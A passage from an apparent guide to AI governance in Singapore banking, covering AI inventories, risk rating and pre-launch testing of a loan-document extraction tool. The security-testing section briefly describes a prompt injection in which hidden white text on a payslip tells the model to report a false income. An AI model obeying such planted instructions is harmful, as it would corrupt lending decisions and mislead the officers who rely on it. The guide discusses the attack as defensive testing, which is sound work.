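Consideration 17, on supporting AI deployment, probably concerns infrastructure. According to Hogan Lovells, under the draft Guidelines a firm's technology should be adequately resilient, safe and cybersecure. For the complaint summariser, the bank would need a test environment separate from live customer records, control over who can change the model, and a way to switch it off without stopping the complaints department. It would also have to store each summary with the original letter so that staff could carry out the monthly check. The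 bank therefore needs that storage as soon as the limit takes effect, even though the date for infrastructure is October 2028.

### How oversight fails and which records show it

Hogan Lovells thinks the Guidelines and the handbook make MAS more likely to examine AI governance in its routine inspections. Most large firms will probably show inspectors a well-drawn chart of committees, but other records give a better idea of whether the arrangements work.

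A system can lose its owner by accident, such as when the manager who launched it changes jobs, or when two departments merge and each believes the other has taken it over. Dalhousie University's *Responsible AI by Design*, a course page, says that a firm has a process but no accountability if it cannot name one person responsible for a consequential decision. To find systems without owners, the firm can compare the owners in its AI inventory with the personnel department's list of leavers. Unanswered alerts and entries such as "Digital Team" in place of a person's name are also warning signs.

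An auditor can see from the minutes whether a committee approves everything. If it approved all 60 proposals in a year, at 12 per one-hour meeting, members had five minutes for each and probably relied on the project team's summary. Risk staff may have turned away weak proposals earlier, so a perfect approval rate does not prove the committee was careless. In that case, the register of proposals would show some that teams withdrew or changed. If it shows none, the auditor could pick a few conditional approvals and check whether anyone met the conditions before launch.

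An overly narrow definition of AI is hard to detect from a bank's AI records, because they omit the tools that the definition excludes. Suppose a bank's policy defines AI as "models developed or purchased by the bank", and its video-meeting software then adds a feature that transcribes and summarises calls at no extra charge. The bank has not developed or bought a model, so nobody reports the feature, and client conversations pass through a system the bank has not assessed. The bank could find the feature by comparing its AI inventory with its list of installed software and suppliers' notices of new features. Network logs and expense claims would help reveal tools that employees had signed up for themselves.

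## Listing every use of AI and rating its risk

A firm cannot control AI that it does not know about, so the toolkit calls for an inventory of the firm's AI (Consideration 6) and a risk rating for each use case (Consideration 5). In practice, a firm opens a short inventory entry when it finds a system and adds the rating later.

The October 2027 date probably applies to both tasks. News reports of the final Guidelines do not define impact, complexity or reliance, the three factors in the rating. A firm that starts from the draft's definitions should therefore check them against Section 4 of the final text.

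### Deciding what counts as AI

The information paper *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* acknowledges that widely accepted definitions of AI, including the OECD's, leave some cases unclear. For example, it says logistic regression may count as both AI and a conventional model. Statisticians used this method to estimate the chance of an event, such as a loan default, long before anyone called it AI. Many simple credit scorecards are based on it. They assign points to each fact about an applicant, and the total predicts whether the applicant will repay.

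Most of the banks MAS reviewed in 2024 defined AI by extending the definition of a model in their existing rules. They usually considered whether a tool's output was uncertain, because uncertainty creates risk whatever the technology. Under this test, the inventory would include a scorecard that predicts defaults but not a program that adds interest at a fixed rate. Some banks gave staff a step-by-step guide or an online portal for classifying tools. The department responsible for model risk often ran the process, and at some banks it settled disputes about whether a tool was AI.

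A bank that defines AI broadly will list most tools that may or may not count as AI. Writing down the reason for each borderline decision helps the bank give the same answer when another department has a similar tool.

### Finding AI that nobody registered

In the draft Guidelines, MAS asked for "systems, policies and procedures to ensure the consistent identification of AI usage", according to Kovrr, a company that sells software for measuring cyber risk. ASIFMA asked MAS whether this meant automated discovery tools, manual attestations or both. In an attestation, a manager signs a statement that their department's list of AI uses is complete. Using both is safer because each method misses different things.

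| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly attestation by department heads | Tools that staff use openly | Tools that staff hide or do not recognise as AI |
| Network logs | Visits to AI websites from work computers | AI on personal phones or inside approved software |
| Purchase records and expense claims | Paid subscriptions | Free tools, and features added to existing products |
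| Questions to suppliers | AI inside purchased products | AI at suppliers that do not reply |
| Watching staff carry out a process | Informal uses and home-made tools | Everything in departments the team has no time to visit |

AI can also arrive in an update to purchased software, as with the call-transcription feature described earlier. In 2024, banks in the MAS review were exploring surveys asking suppliers whether their products contained AI, and contract terms requiring suppliers to give notice before adding any. A bank's technology staff can keep new AI features switched off until someone has rated their risk.

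Employees who signed up for an AI tool themselves may not report it if they expect a reprimand and a ban. A bank could promise not to punish anyone who reports a tool within, say, two months. It could also offer an approved alternative to those who lose a tool, because staff who still need to summarise long documents will otherwise find another website.

A firm can also estimate how much AI it has missed, with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The following example is not from the toolkit. Suppose a bank's department heads report 80 uses of AI. A separate search of network and purchase records finds 50, of which 40 are already on the department heads' list. The department heads therefore reported 80% of the uses that the search found. If they reported the same share of all uses, the bank has about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 90 different uses,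 so about ten are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because both methods tend to miss the same obscure tools.

### What an inventory entry contains

One purpose of an inventory is to keep each AI system within the use and country the bank approved it for. Each entry must therefore record those limits as well as the fact that the system exists.

The table shows an entry for the complaint summariser, the example generative system from earlier sections. Its fields are among those that *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* found in banks' inventories, but the details are invented.

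| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and approved scope | Summarises written complaints for complaints staff. Not approved for phone calls or for deciding compensation |
| Country | Singapore |
| Model type and output | Language model that produces a summary of up to 150 words |
| Supplier and version | Supplier A, version 3.1, through the supplier's online service |
| Systems it depends on | Complaints database |
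| Systems that depend on it | Monthly complaints report to senior management |
| Personal data | Names, contact details and account information |
| Status | In use since March 2026 |
| Risk rating | Medium, last reviewed in February 2026 |
| Approvals and exceptions | Approved by the risk department. Exception until March 2027 because the supplier will not describe its training data |
| People | Owner: head of complaints. Developer and reviewer also named |

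The field for systems that depend on this one is easy to neglect. If the summariser starts leaving out reports of fraud, the monthly report that relies on it will understate fraud too, and senior managers may think fraud has fallen.

ASIFMA warned that keeping every field for every tool would be a heavy burden, and proposed a shorter entry for lower-risk uses. This is reasonable if the shorter entry contains enough to show that the risk is low. For a tool that finds free meeting rooms, a bank could record the purpose, the owner, the data it uses, who acts on its output and the rating.

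The system's owner should update the entry, since they are usually the first to hear of a change. But owners forget, particularly when a project is late. A central team can set the format and chase missing updates, but this will work better if owners cannot move a system to its next stage until its entry is current. A few banks in the 2024 review used their inventory software to set checkpoints at different stages of a system's life. A technology team could likewise refuse to release a new version until its inventory entry is up to date.

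Most of those banks had dedicated software for the inventory. A few used spreadsheets, which MAS found more prone to problems such as outdated records. A spreadsheet is still the sensible choice for an adviser with eight employees and two AI tools.

Trials belong in the inventory as well. Banks typically limited their generative AI pilots to a set period and number of users. Recording each trial's end date helps enforce the time limit. Without one, a popular trial can become a permanent system that nobody has reviewed.

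### Recording models, systems and use cases together

Kovrr quotes the draft as calling for "an accurate and up-to-date inventory of AI use cases, systems or models". The "or" lets a firm choose which of the three to list. Consideration 6 refers to use cases, which suits the risk rating because risk depends on what the AI is used for.

However, faults often begin in the model. If a supplier finds a security flaw in a language model, the bank needs to know within hours which of its activities depend on that model. It can find them quickly if it keeps one entry per use case and links each entry to the system and model behind it. One bank in MAS's review had built an inventory of use cases that drew on its model inventory and its records of data, technology and operations. Yeo reports that DBS, Singapore's largest bank, also assesses the materiality of use cases and tracks all its AI models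 in a central repository.

These links also reveal risks that no single rating shows. Ten departments might each have a low-risk tool that runs on the same supplier's model, and an outage would stop all ten at once. A few banks in the review used their inventories to monitor these combined risks and connections.

ASIFMA asked whether several agents on one underlying system needed separate inventory entries, which it feared could make an inventory unmanageable. A workable rule is to give agents separate entries when their purposes or powers differ. Three agents that gather documents for the same card dispute could share an entry, but an agent that can refund the customer should have its own.

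### Impact, complexity and reliance

According to Hogan Lovells, the draft had firms judge impact by the possible consequences of a failure for themselves, their customers and other stakeholders. Impact rises with the number of people affected and with how severe and permanent the harm to them could be. A customer can ignore an irrelevant advertisement, but may be unable to pay the rent if the bank wrongly freezes their account. Impact is lower if staff would notice the mistake quickly and could undo it.

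Firms need more precise definitions than this to score consistently. The banks MAS reviewed considered financial, operational, regulatory and reputational effects, and a few wrote separate definitions for different functions. For example, a bank might give the highest impact score to any lending system that could wrongly refuse more than 1,000 applicants. In its anti-money-laundering work, it might give the same score to any system that could cause it to fail to file a report required by law.

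In the draft, complexity depended on the technology, how the firm applied it and the data it used. A scorecard with ten inputs is simple because an analyst can calculate its result by hand. Complexity rises when nobody can trace how the inputs led to the output, when the firm tries a technology in an unfamiliar area, or when the data is free text or images.

Most ASIFMA members did not want complexity to be a main factor, since a simple model can do serious harm and a complex internal tool may do very little. They are right about the harm, but impact measures only how bad a failure would be. Complexity gives some indication of how likely a failure is and how long it might go unnoticed. An analyst who can read a scorecard may spot that it gives points for the wrong thing, but a similar error is much harder to spot in a language model.

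Reliance covers how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee the process. It is low when a person makes each decision and has enough time and information to disagree with the system, and high when the system acts by itself, as some agents do. The firm should base the score on how the system is used in practice. If the procedure requires a loan officer to review every recommendation, but the officer approves 200 an hour, the bank is relying on the system almost as much as it would without any review.

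### Two ways of combining the scores

Neither Linklaters nor Hogan Lovells reports a scoring formula in the toolkit, and MAS's 2024 paper says only that banks used quantitative and qualitative measures. The following method, which scores each factor from 1 to 3, is therefore an illustration.

A bank using this method could add up the scores and treat a total of 3 or 4 as low risk, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as high. Or it could use only the highest score, treating 1 as low, 2 as medium and 3 as high.

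| System | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Total | Rating by total | Rating by highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple credit scorecard, with staff reviewing each result | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Medium | High |
| Internal document summariser | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Low | Medium |
| Fraud-handling agent | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | High | High |

The scorecard gets a 3 for impact because it could lead the bank to refuse credit to thousands of people. The fraud agent investigates suspicious payments and can block a card without asking anyone. It gets a 2 because the bank can usually unblock the card within hours.

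When a bank adds the scores, a low score on one factor can offset a high score on another. This makes some sense for reliance, because a careful reviewer will catch some of the scorecard's mistakes before they reach an applicant. It makes less sense for complexity, because a simple scorecard built on the wrong data could lead the bank to refuse as many people as a complicated one would. Adding also treats a point of complexity as equal to a point of impact, which a bank would struggle to justify.

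The highest-score rule prevents low scores from offsetting a high one, but it puts many more systems in the top group. Of the 27 possible combinations of the three scores, 10 are high by total and 19 are high by highest score. The highest-score rule never gives a lower rating than the total. Real systems will not be spread evenly across the combinations, so a bank should try both rules on its own inventory.

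The extra high-risk ratings cost money because each one requires an independent review. Suppose a bank has 300 use cases and each review takes ten days. If rating by total score makes 60 of them high-risk, the bank would need 600 days of work, or roughly three full-time reviewers. If rating by highest score makes 120 high-risk, it would need 1,200 days, or five or six reviewers. If the bank adopts this stricter rule without hiring anyone, the reviewers will have to spend half as long on each system, including the most dangerous ones.

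Both rules also produce an odd result for an agent that books meeting rooms without supervision. It might score 1 for impact and 3 for both complexity and reliance, which would make it high-risk under either rule. Its total would even be higher than the credit scorecard's.

A bank could avoid this by letting impact set the rating and moving it up one level if complexity or reliance scores 3. The scorecard would then be rated high, the summariser low, the fraud agent high and the room-booking agent medium. That ranking is easier to defend and partly reflects ASIFMA's view that complexity should be secondary. Before adopting any rule, the bank should try it on about 20 systems that its staff know well and check whether the results make sense to them. It should then keep the rule unchanged so that project teams cannot argue for whichever version gives them a lower rating.

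### Who assigns the rating and when to repeat it

The draft expected firms to assign clear responsibility for identifying AI, keeping the inventory and carrying out the risk assessments. An AI system's owner knows most about how staff will use it, but also has the most to gain from a low rating. A bank could ask the owner to score each risk factor and explain each score in writing, then have someone in the risk department check the scores against the evidence. If the two disagree, the higher rating should apply until a named executive or committee decides.

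The readiness checklist from the compliance consultancy Waystone (2026) covers whether a firm applies its assessments consistently and documents them. A firm can test consistency by having two assessors separately score the same description of a system. If one gives it a total of 5 and the other 8, the definitions are too loose.

The bank should first rate a system when someone proposes it, because the rating determines how much work the project will involve. The design may change during development, so the bank should check the rating again before launch. After that, the bank should review the rating regularly and keep a list of changes that trigger a new one. These could include a new country, a different group of users, a new source of data, a new model or less human checking.

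A new use of the same software can also change the rating. If analysts began pasting the document summariser's output into letters to customers, the summariser's impact score would rise from 1 to 2 and its total from 4 to 5, which would make it a medium risk. The technology department would have no reason to notice, so the owner has to report the change.

Most banks in the 2024 review had processes for checking that ratings remained appropriate. They also reviewed how they measured risk. For example, a bank would update its measure of financial impact if a business line had changed since the bank chose that measure.

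### Risk before and after controls

Risk managers usually distinguish inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls, from residual risk, which is what remains once the controls are working. The fraud agent's inherent risk is high. To reduce the risk, the bank might limit how many cards the agent can block in an hour and set up a phone line customers can call to have a wrongly blocked card restored within 15 minutes. With both controls working, the bank might judge the residual risk to be medium.

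Inherent risk should set the depth of testing and review, and residual risk should inform the decision to launch. If the bank used residual risk for both, a project team could get a medium rating just by promising the phone line, and so avoid the independent review that would have checked whether anyone answered it.

The bank could count human review twice, because the reliance score already reflects it. The credit scorecard scores 1 for reliance only because staff review its results. If the bank also lists that review as a control, it could lower the rating a second time for the same reason. Without the review, the scorecard would score 3 for reliance and 7 in total, which is high-risk under either rule. The bank can include human review in the reliance score or treat it as a separate control, but it should use the same method for every system.

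### What the rating changes

Under the draft, a firm would use the rating to decide how much to test a system and how fully staff should be able to explain its results. Most banks in MAS's review had baseline standards for all AI and added stricter ones for higher-risk systems. For example, a bank's standards might look like this.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Basic checks of accuracy and security | Basic checks, plus tests on the bank's own data | All medium-level tests, plus unusual cases and results for different customer groups |
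| Review of the developers' work | A colleague | A developer from another team | Reviewers independent of the developers |
| Approval | Owner | Owner and risk department | AI committee |
| Next full review | Within two years | Within a year | Within six months |

Banks differed most over independent review. One required it for all AI and varied its depth with the risk rating. Most of the others required it only for higher-risk systems and used peer review for the rest. A peer reviewer may work in another development team under the same manager, and may be reluctant to delay a colleague's launch.

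If a bank requires independent review only for high-risk systems and uses peer review for medium-risk ones, lowering a system's rating from high to medium can remove its only independent review. The bank should therefore examine scores just below the high threshold more closely than the rest. It could send a sample of medium-risk systems to the independent reviewers each year to check whether peer review has missed anything serious.

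Ratings also affect what happens after launch. The banks reviewed critical systems more often and more thoroughly, and considered how serious an incident was when deciding whom to tell. A high rating therefore means extra work for the system's owner for as long as the system runs.

### How inventories and ratings go wrong

An inventory of AI uses can become out of date within months. Common signs are entries for systems that staff no longer use, entries for model versions that the supplier has withdrawn, and a rush of updates just before each audit. An auditor could pick 30 entries and compare each with the system itself. The auditor should also pick 30 AI tools found in the departments and look for them in the inventory, because checking only existing entries won't reveal missing ones.

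Small samples like these can reveal a problem but cannot measure it precisely. If three of the 30 entries have the wrong model version, the error rate across the inventory could plausibly be between about 2% and 27%. The auditor would learn more by finding out why the three owners did not update their entries. Perhaps the supplier sent its notices to an employee who had left.

Ratings can drift downwards because project teams want to avoid review. If a high rating starts at a total of 7, and an inventory has 40 systems at 6 but only five at 7, the bank should re-examine the 40. Reliance is the easiest score to reduce, since a team can write "a human reviews all outputs" without changing how anyone works. An auditor can test this claim by asking for examples of outputs that the reviewer corrected.

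The bank could also have risk staff rescore some systems without seeing the owners' scores. Honest disagreements should go in both directions. If ten scores differ and the risk staff's are higher in nine or more, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times. The owners may be scoring their systems too low, or the risk staff may simply be more cautious, so both groups should go through the evidence for a few systems together. The bank could also check how long an independent review takes, because teams have a strong reason to avoid a high rating if it delays their launch by three months.

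General-purpose assistants cause a different problem. Suppose a bank gives 5,000 employees an assistant that can write, summarise and answer questions, and rates it low-risk because most people use it to tidy up emails. If a personnel manager then uses it to rank job applicants, and a relationship manager asks it which bonds would suit a retired client, the inventory will still list one low-risk assistant and omit both of these riskier uses.

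The bank can record the assistant once as a system and then list the kinds of use it permits, since it could not list every question employees ask. Tidying up internal text could remain low-risk. Drafting replies to customers could be a separate medium-risk entry, with a rule that an employee checks each reply. Ranking applicants or recommending investments would each need its own proposal, rating and approval before anyone tried it.

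Employees will not always know which kind of use their request falls under, so the rules need examples from their jobs. The bank could also review a random sample of requests each month, after telling staff about the reviews and removing personal details where possible. If the sample contains several requests about suitable investments, the bank can block such requests or assess investment advice as a new use case.

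## Checking data, design and performance before launch

A system's risk rating determines how thoroughly the project team should check it. Five of the toolkit's Considerations cover checks before launch: purpose and design (7), permission to use data (8), data quality (9), guardrails and metrics (11), and testing and review (12). These checks belong to the life-cycle controls, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 7 October 2028. Public accounts of the final Guidelines only outline the controls, so the details here come from the draft, and a firm should confirm them against Section 5 of the final text.

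In an example that is not from the toolkit, a bank's home-loan department receives 100,000 documents a year with its applications, including payslips, tax assessments, bank statements and contracts for existing loans. Staff copy the facts by hand. The bank wants a language model to read each document and fill in up to 12 fields, such as monthly income and outstanding debt. A credit officer will use those fields to decide on the loan.

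The bank rates this use as high-risk. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) also treats document extraction for underwriting as high-risk.

Linklaters' summary of the Considerations does not cover what evidence a team should produce or who can stop a project, so the last two columns of this table are illustrative.

| Consideration | Question | Evidence | Who can stop the project |
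|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Purpose and design | Should a language model do this job, and in this way? | Design document listing permitted uses and the alternatives the team considered | Head of lending, as the system's owner |
| 8. Use of data | May the bank use these documents for this purpose? | Register of data sets, with the purpose, storage location and deletion date of each | Data protection officer |
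| 9. Data quality | Are the documents readable and typical, and are the test answers right? | Test set with agreed answers, and a note of its gaps | Head of data management |
| 11. Guardrails and metrics | What will limit errors, and how many are too many? | List of guardrails matched to risks, and pass marks set before testing | Risk department |
| 12. Testing and review | Does the finished system meet the pass marks? | Test results and the reviewer's report | Independent reviewer or AI committee |

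The MindForge Consortium recommended "stage gates" of this kind, checkpoints a project must pass before continuing, so that controls start early. Stopping a project is much easier in its second week than after the bank has spent six months on it and told staff when to expect the tool.

### Purpose and design

The team should first consider whether the job needs a language model. One government office issues the tax assessments in a standard layout, so conventional software could read the figures from fixed positions on the page. Payslips come from thousands of employers in different layouts, which makes a language model more useful. The Association of Banks in Singapore also suggests considering a smaller language model for tasks that need accuracy and predictability rather than creative answers.

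The head of lending also needs to know at the start how much staff time it takes to run the tool safely, because there will later be pressure to make the tool worthwhile by cutting the checks. If the tool saves six minutes of copying per document, it saves 10,000 hours a year. If an officer spends four minutes checking each document, checking takes 6,667 hours and the saving falls to 3,333. If the risk department insists on two separate checks, checking would take 13,333 hours and the bank would lose time overall. The Association advises banks not to implement a use if they lack the resources to do so responsibly.

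Some design decisions prevent errors that no later test could remove. The tool should leave a field blank when the document does not contain the answer, and give the page and line for every figure. It should only extract facts, leaving the officer to judge whether the applicant can afford the loan. The design document should also list uses that the bank has not approved, such as identifying high-income applicants for the marketing department.

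### Permission to use the documents

Applicants sent their payslips so that the bank could assess a loan. Extracting their income fits that purpose, but training a model on the payslips is a different use, and the bank needs to establish separately that it is allowed. The documents also contain information about people who did not apply, such as a spouse who shares a bank account.

According to Hogan Lovells, the draft Guidelines extended data governance to ownership, access and intellectual property rights. Five of the eight legal risks in the MindForge Consortium's white paper concern data: where the bank may store it, who owns it, whether anyone transfers it without permission, how the bank protects privacy, and whether the bank can keep or delete records as the law requires.

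For the loan tool, the data protection officer could trace one test document from upload to deletion. The supplier's service might keep a copy for 30 days to investigate misuse, or send documents to another country when its local computers are busy. If the team cannot find out where the copies go, the officer should stop the project until they know.

Testing also uses personal data, and teams often forget to ask permission to use it. Developers can replace names and identity numbers in the test documents with invented ones, but they should keep the original layout, handwriting and poor scans, because a retyped payslip would be easier to read than the real one. For fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, the Association of Banks in Singapore recommends examples that are accurate and not sensitive. Invented payslips would not be sensitive, but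 they may be too similar to each other to teach the model much.

### Data quality

Hogan Lovells reports that, under the draft, data should be representative and fit for purpose throughout a system's life. A bank that uses a vendor's language model cannot inspect most of the data used to train it, but the bank does control the documents it feeds into the model, the examples in its prompts and the test set.

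The Association of Banks in Singapore leaves training data out of its guardrails because banks have little influence over that data. It treats system design and data acquisition as mainly the model developer's job. This is reasonable for training a general-purpose model, but a bank still has to design its own use of the model and gather its own test data. The guardrails therefore help most with Considerations 11 and 12, and a team needs other guidance for 7, 8 and 9.

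To build the test set, two employees could separately read each document and record the 12 facts, with a senior officer settling any differences. If the two employees disagree on monthly income in 5% of payslips, one may be counting overtime and the other not. In that case, the bank needs a clearer definition of income before it can judge whether the tool is right.

The test set should include documents that staff find difficult, such as phone photographs, faded copies, 80-page contracts and payslips in other languages. The documents developers use while writing the model's instructions must stay out of the final test. Otherwise the developers can adjust the instructions until the tool handles those documents, and learn little about how it will handle new ones.

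### Choosing tests from a list of 39 risks

The white paper lists 39 major risks of generative AI under seven headings. Few teams could test for all of them, and some hardly apply to this tool. For example, staff are unlikely to think they are dealing with a human when the tool gives them a table of figures. For each risk, the team can ask how it might arise in this system, who would be harmed and which test would reveal it. This table adapts risks from the MindForge Consortium's list to the loan tool and gives illustrative tests.

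| Heading | How the risk could arise | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | The tool makes more mistakes with documents from self-employed applicants | Compare error rates between groups of applicants |
| Ethics and impact | The bank refuses someone because of a wrong figure | Follow each test error through to the loan decision |
| Accountability and governance | Officers do not have time to check the fields | Plant errors and count how many officers find at normal working speed |
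| Transparency and explainability | An officer cannot tell where a figure came from | Follow the page references and see whether the lines support the figures |
| Legal and regulatory | The supplier stores documents in a country the bank has not approved | Trace a test document through the supplier's service |
| Monitoring and stability | The tool fills in a figure that is not in the document | Remove the figure from some documents and see whether the field stays blank |
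| Cyber and data security | Text hidden in a document changes the tool's answer | Submit documents containing hidden instructions |

The team should write down why it left out a risk. If someone later turns the tool into a chatbot for applicants, the next reviewer can then see that the reason for ignoring offensive language no longer holds.

The banks' association also started from this taxonomy. Its members chose the 14 risks they considered most common and kept ten for their guardrails. They left the other four (data leakage, suppliers' accountability, the location of data and models, and intellectual property protection for AI output) to committees on cybersecurity and suppliers. That division made sense for a committee of data managers, but a team that worked only from the ten risks would miss one of the loan tool's most important tests, because a leak of applicants' payslips is among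 the worst things that could happen with it.

### The banking association's nine guardrails

The Association published its guardrails handbook on 24 March 2026, four days after the MAS toolkit, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, though the handbook's cover is dated May 2025. Ten banks began writing it in January 2024, with support from Accenture and MAS. They drew on more than 30 of their own uses of generative AI and sorted these into seven categories: coding, transcribing speech, extracting or summarising documents, translation, creating content, searching for knowledge and improving processes.

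An Excel workbook accompanies the text. A user looks up the category's usual risks on one sheet, the guardrails for those risks on a second, and the detailed controls on a third. The handbook has 44 numbered controls. The Association of Banks in Singapore warns that the lists are not exhaustive and that each bank must still assess its own use.

One of its two worked examples, document extraction and summarisation, is similar to the loan tool. The table gives the Association's main suggestions for this use and its estimate of how hard each guardrail is to implement.

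| Guardrail | Difficulty | Suggestions for extracting or summarising documents |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise governance and training | Moderate | The same for every use |
| Filtering and control | Lower | Set randomness to zero, tell the model to cite sources, and reject irrelevant requests |
| Customised model design | Higher | For riskier uses, fine-tune the model on good examples written by people |
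| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) | Moderate | Try to provoke inaccurate or offensive output, and vary the wording of requests |
| Prompt design | Lower | Break the task into steps and include examples of good summaries |
| Monitoring and validation | Moderate | Measure how similar the output is in meaning to the source |
| Human review | Moderate | Check samples, or every extracted item if the risk is very high |
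| User feedback | Lower | Let users flag inaccurate summaries inside the tool |
| User transparency and consent | Lower | Label AI output and remind users to check it |

A simple internal tool may need only a few of the cheaper guardrails. The Association recommends that a bank add more if the tool interacts with customers, behaves unpredictably or could cause serious harm.

Some of the suggestions suit summaries better than figures. A score that measures similarity of meaning could miss an error that turns "monthly income of S$5,000" into "monthly income of S$50,000", because the two phrases are very similar. An ordinary program would be more useful, since it could check that the figure appears on the page the tool cites and that gross pay minus deductions equals net pay. It would catch an invented figure, though not a real figure in the wrong field.

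Setting the randomness (or "temperature") to zero makes the model choose the most likely next word each time. This makes its answers more consistent, but if the most likely answer is wrong, the model will keep giving it. The Association notes that such settings may be unavailable when a bank buys a finished product.

It also proposes having a second model check the first model's output. The bank should test how often the second model catches real errors, because both models may misread a blurred digit in the same way.

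Customised model design is labelled "higher", but a team should not rule out everything in that group. The group includes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in trusted documents and gives them to the model along with the question. A bank can do this without retraining the model.

The other worked example is code generation. The banks expected to rent most of their coding assistants from large cloud companies. Developers can use the same assistant to tidy a comment or to write part of a payment system, so the Association of Banks in Singapore suggests some guardrails for all users and stricter ones for high-risk work. It treats finding errors or drafting documentation as potentially low-risk, and producing or translating large volumes of code with little human involvement as high-risk.

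Red teamers can ask a coding assistant for something impossible, or try to get it to write code with a security flaw. They can then run the code, which gives a clearer result than debating whether a summary is fair. A bank can also automatically scan all generated code for known flaws. The Association wrote in 2025 that putting AI-generated software straight into production without verification was not feasible. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so a bank should retest them before deciding how much developers must check by hand. A payment system would still need thorough testing, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

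### Setting the pass marks

The team should choose its metrics and pass marks before it sees any results, because afterwards it may be tempted to accept whatever error rate it finds. For the loan tool, the main metric could be the share of documents with a serious error, meaning a wrong or missing fact that could change the lending decision. The employees' own error rate is a sensible comparison, as with the limit for the complaint summariser.

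The bank needs to limit unnecessary blanks as well as wrong figures, because the tool could avoid nearly all wrong figures by leaving most fields blank. The bank might also set a minimum share of correct page references and require that no document cause the tool to reveal another applicant's data.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance on automated testing from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), separates multiple-choice tests from open-ended ones, which have many possible correct answers. Graders of open-ended tests often use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Extraction is easier to grade than a summary or an essay because the employees have already agreed on the right figure, and a simple program can compare the tool's figure with it. If the bank later adds a written summary of each application, it will need a rubric with criteria such as "mentions every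 existing debt".

High scores on publicly available finance tests can help the bank shortlist models, but the questions usually come as clean text, so the scores may not show how well a model reads a photo of a creased payslip.

### What 300 documents without an error show

Suppose the team picks 300 documents at random, and the tool makes no serious error in any of them. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. At 100,000 documents a year, that still allows up to about 1,000 with a serious error.

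This is an upper limit, and the real rate may be much lower. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of documents gives a quick estimate of the limit. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the bank would have to test about 3,000 documents and again find no errors. A single error in the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation should use the number of documents, 300, rather than the number of fields, which may be as high as 3,600. The fields are not independent, because one bad scan can spoil all 12 in a document.

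The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the documents the tool will meet and that the graders notice every error. There are several ways for this to go wrong:

- The sample leaves out difficult documents. Staff may have collected the test files from a folder of clean PDFs, for example.
- It contains too few of an important type. If 10% of documents are phone photographs, a random sample of 300 will have about 30. No errors in 30 still allows an error rate of about 9.5%, or 950 of the 10,000 photographs the bank receives each year.
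- Many of the documents are alike. A hundred payslips from one employer's payroll software show little more than ten would.
- The developers have already used the sample. If they found four errors, changed the instructions and ran the same 300 again, a clean second result mainly shows that they fixed those four.
- The graders saw the tool's answer first and were inclined to agree with it. If they missed a fifth of the errors, the limit would rise from 1% to about 1.25%.
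- The supplier has changed the model since the test.

A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct any of these faults. If the team has time to check only 300 more documents, it would probably learn more from 300 photographs than from another random sample.

### Fairness, explainability, security and reproducibility

A tool can be accurate overall but perform poorly for some applicants. To test fairness, the team could take 400 documents from salaried applicants and 400 from self-employed ones. It might find serious errors in 4 of the first group (1%) and 12 of the second (3%). If the tool were equally accurate for both groups, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 20. The team should then examine the errors, because if most of them understate income, self-employed people will be refused more often. Blank fields matter too, because applicants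 may wait longer while an officer fills them in.

Explainability is harder to achieve with a language model, and the Association of Banks in Singapore leaves it out because it considers this something banks cannot yet control. A bank can't drop explainability for that reason, since the draft Guidelines tied it to the risk rating. For the loan tool, the bank has to show which line of which document a figure came from, but does not have to explain how the model works internally. A tester can check this by following 200 references. The model's own explanation of its reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may not match how the model arrived at the figure.

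The applicant also needs an explanation. A credit officer should be able to tell the applicant which income figure the bank used, and the applicant should be able to correct it. The Association's controls include contacting affected people to correct an AI output or decision.

Security testers pose as dishonest applicants. Sanganeria lists prompt injection and data leakage among the new dangers of generative AI. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions for the model into the material it reads. For example, an applicant could add white text to the white background of a payslip, telling the model to report an income of S$20,000, and an officer looking at the payslip would not see it.

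If testers try 50 such documents and none works, the bank cannot apply the sampling calculation to the result, because honest documents arrive more or less at random, while an attacker keeps trying until something works and then uses it repeatedly. The bank should therefore also limit what a successful attack could do, for instance by preventing the tool from opening any other applicant's file. Hogan Lovells reports that the draft Guidelines included secure environments and role-based access.

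Under the draft, documentation should also be detailed enough for an independent person to understand a system and potentially reproduce its results. The bank can check this by giving someone outside the team the project's records, including the model version, instructions, settings and test documents, and asking them to rerun the test. The results may differ slightly even with the same settings, so the bank should decide in advance how much difference to accept. It should also save the original outputs, because the supplier may withdraw that version of the model.

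All these demands rise with the risk of the use. The following scale is an illustration.

| | Low: summarises internal memos | Medium: extracts dates from old contracts for filing | High: extracts income and debts for lending decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No separate test | Error rates by language | Error rates by group of applicants, and the effect on loan decisions |
| Explainability | Label on AI output | Link to the contract | Link to the exact line, and an explanation the officer can give the applicant |
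| Human oversight | Reader checks anything important | Staff check a monthly sample | Officer checks every field, and the bank measures how many errors officers miss |
| Security | Normal access controls | Basic tests with hidden instructions | Attacks by specialists from outside the project team |
| Reproducibility | Record of the model version | Instructions and settings as well | Full records, and a rerun by someone else |

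### Whether human review makes the tool safe

Project teams often respond to concerns about errors by saying that a person checks the output. How much this helps depends on how many errors the person catches. If the tool makes serious errors in 1,000 documents a year, 100 of those documents will still affect a lending decision if officers catch 90% of the errors, and 500 will if they catch half.

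Checking a tool that is usually right is difficult. If 1% of documents contain an error, an officer who checks 40 a day will see one every two or three days. After weeks of seeing mostly correct figures, the officer may start to approve them at a glance. Psychologists call this excessive trust in automated advice "automation bias", and they have found it in trained professionals such as pilots and doctors, so experience alone is not a reliable protection.

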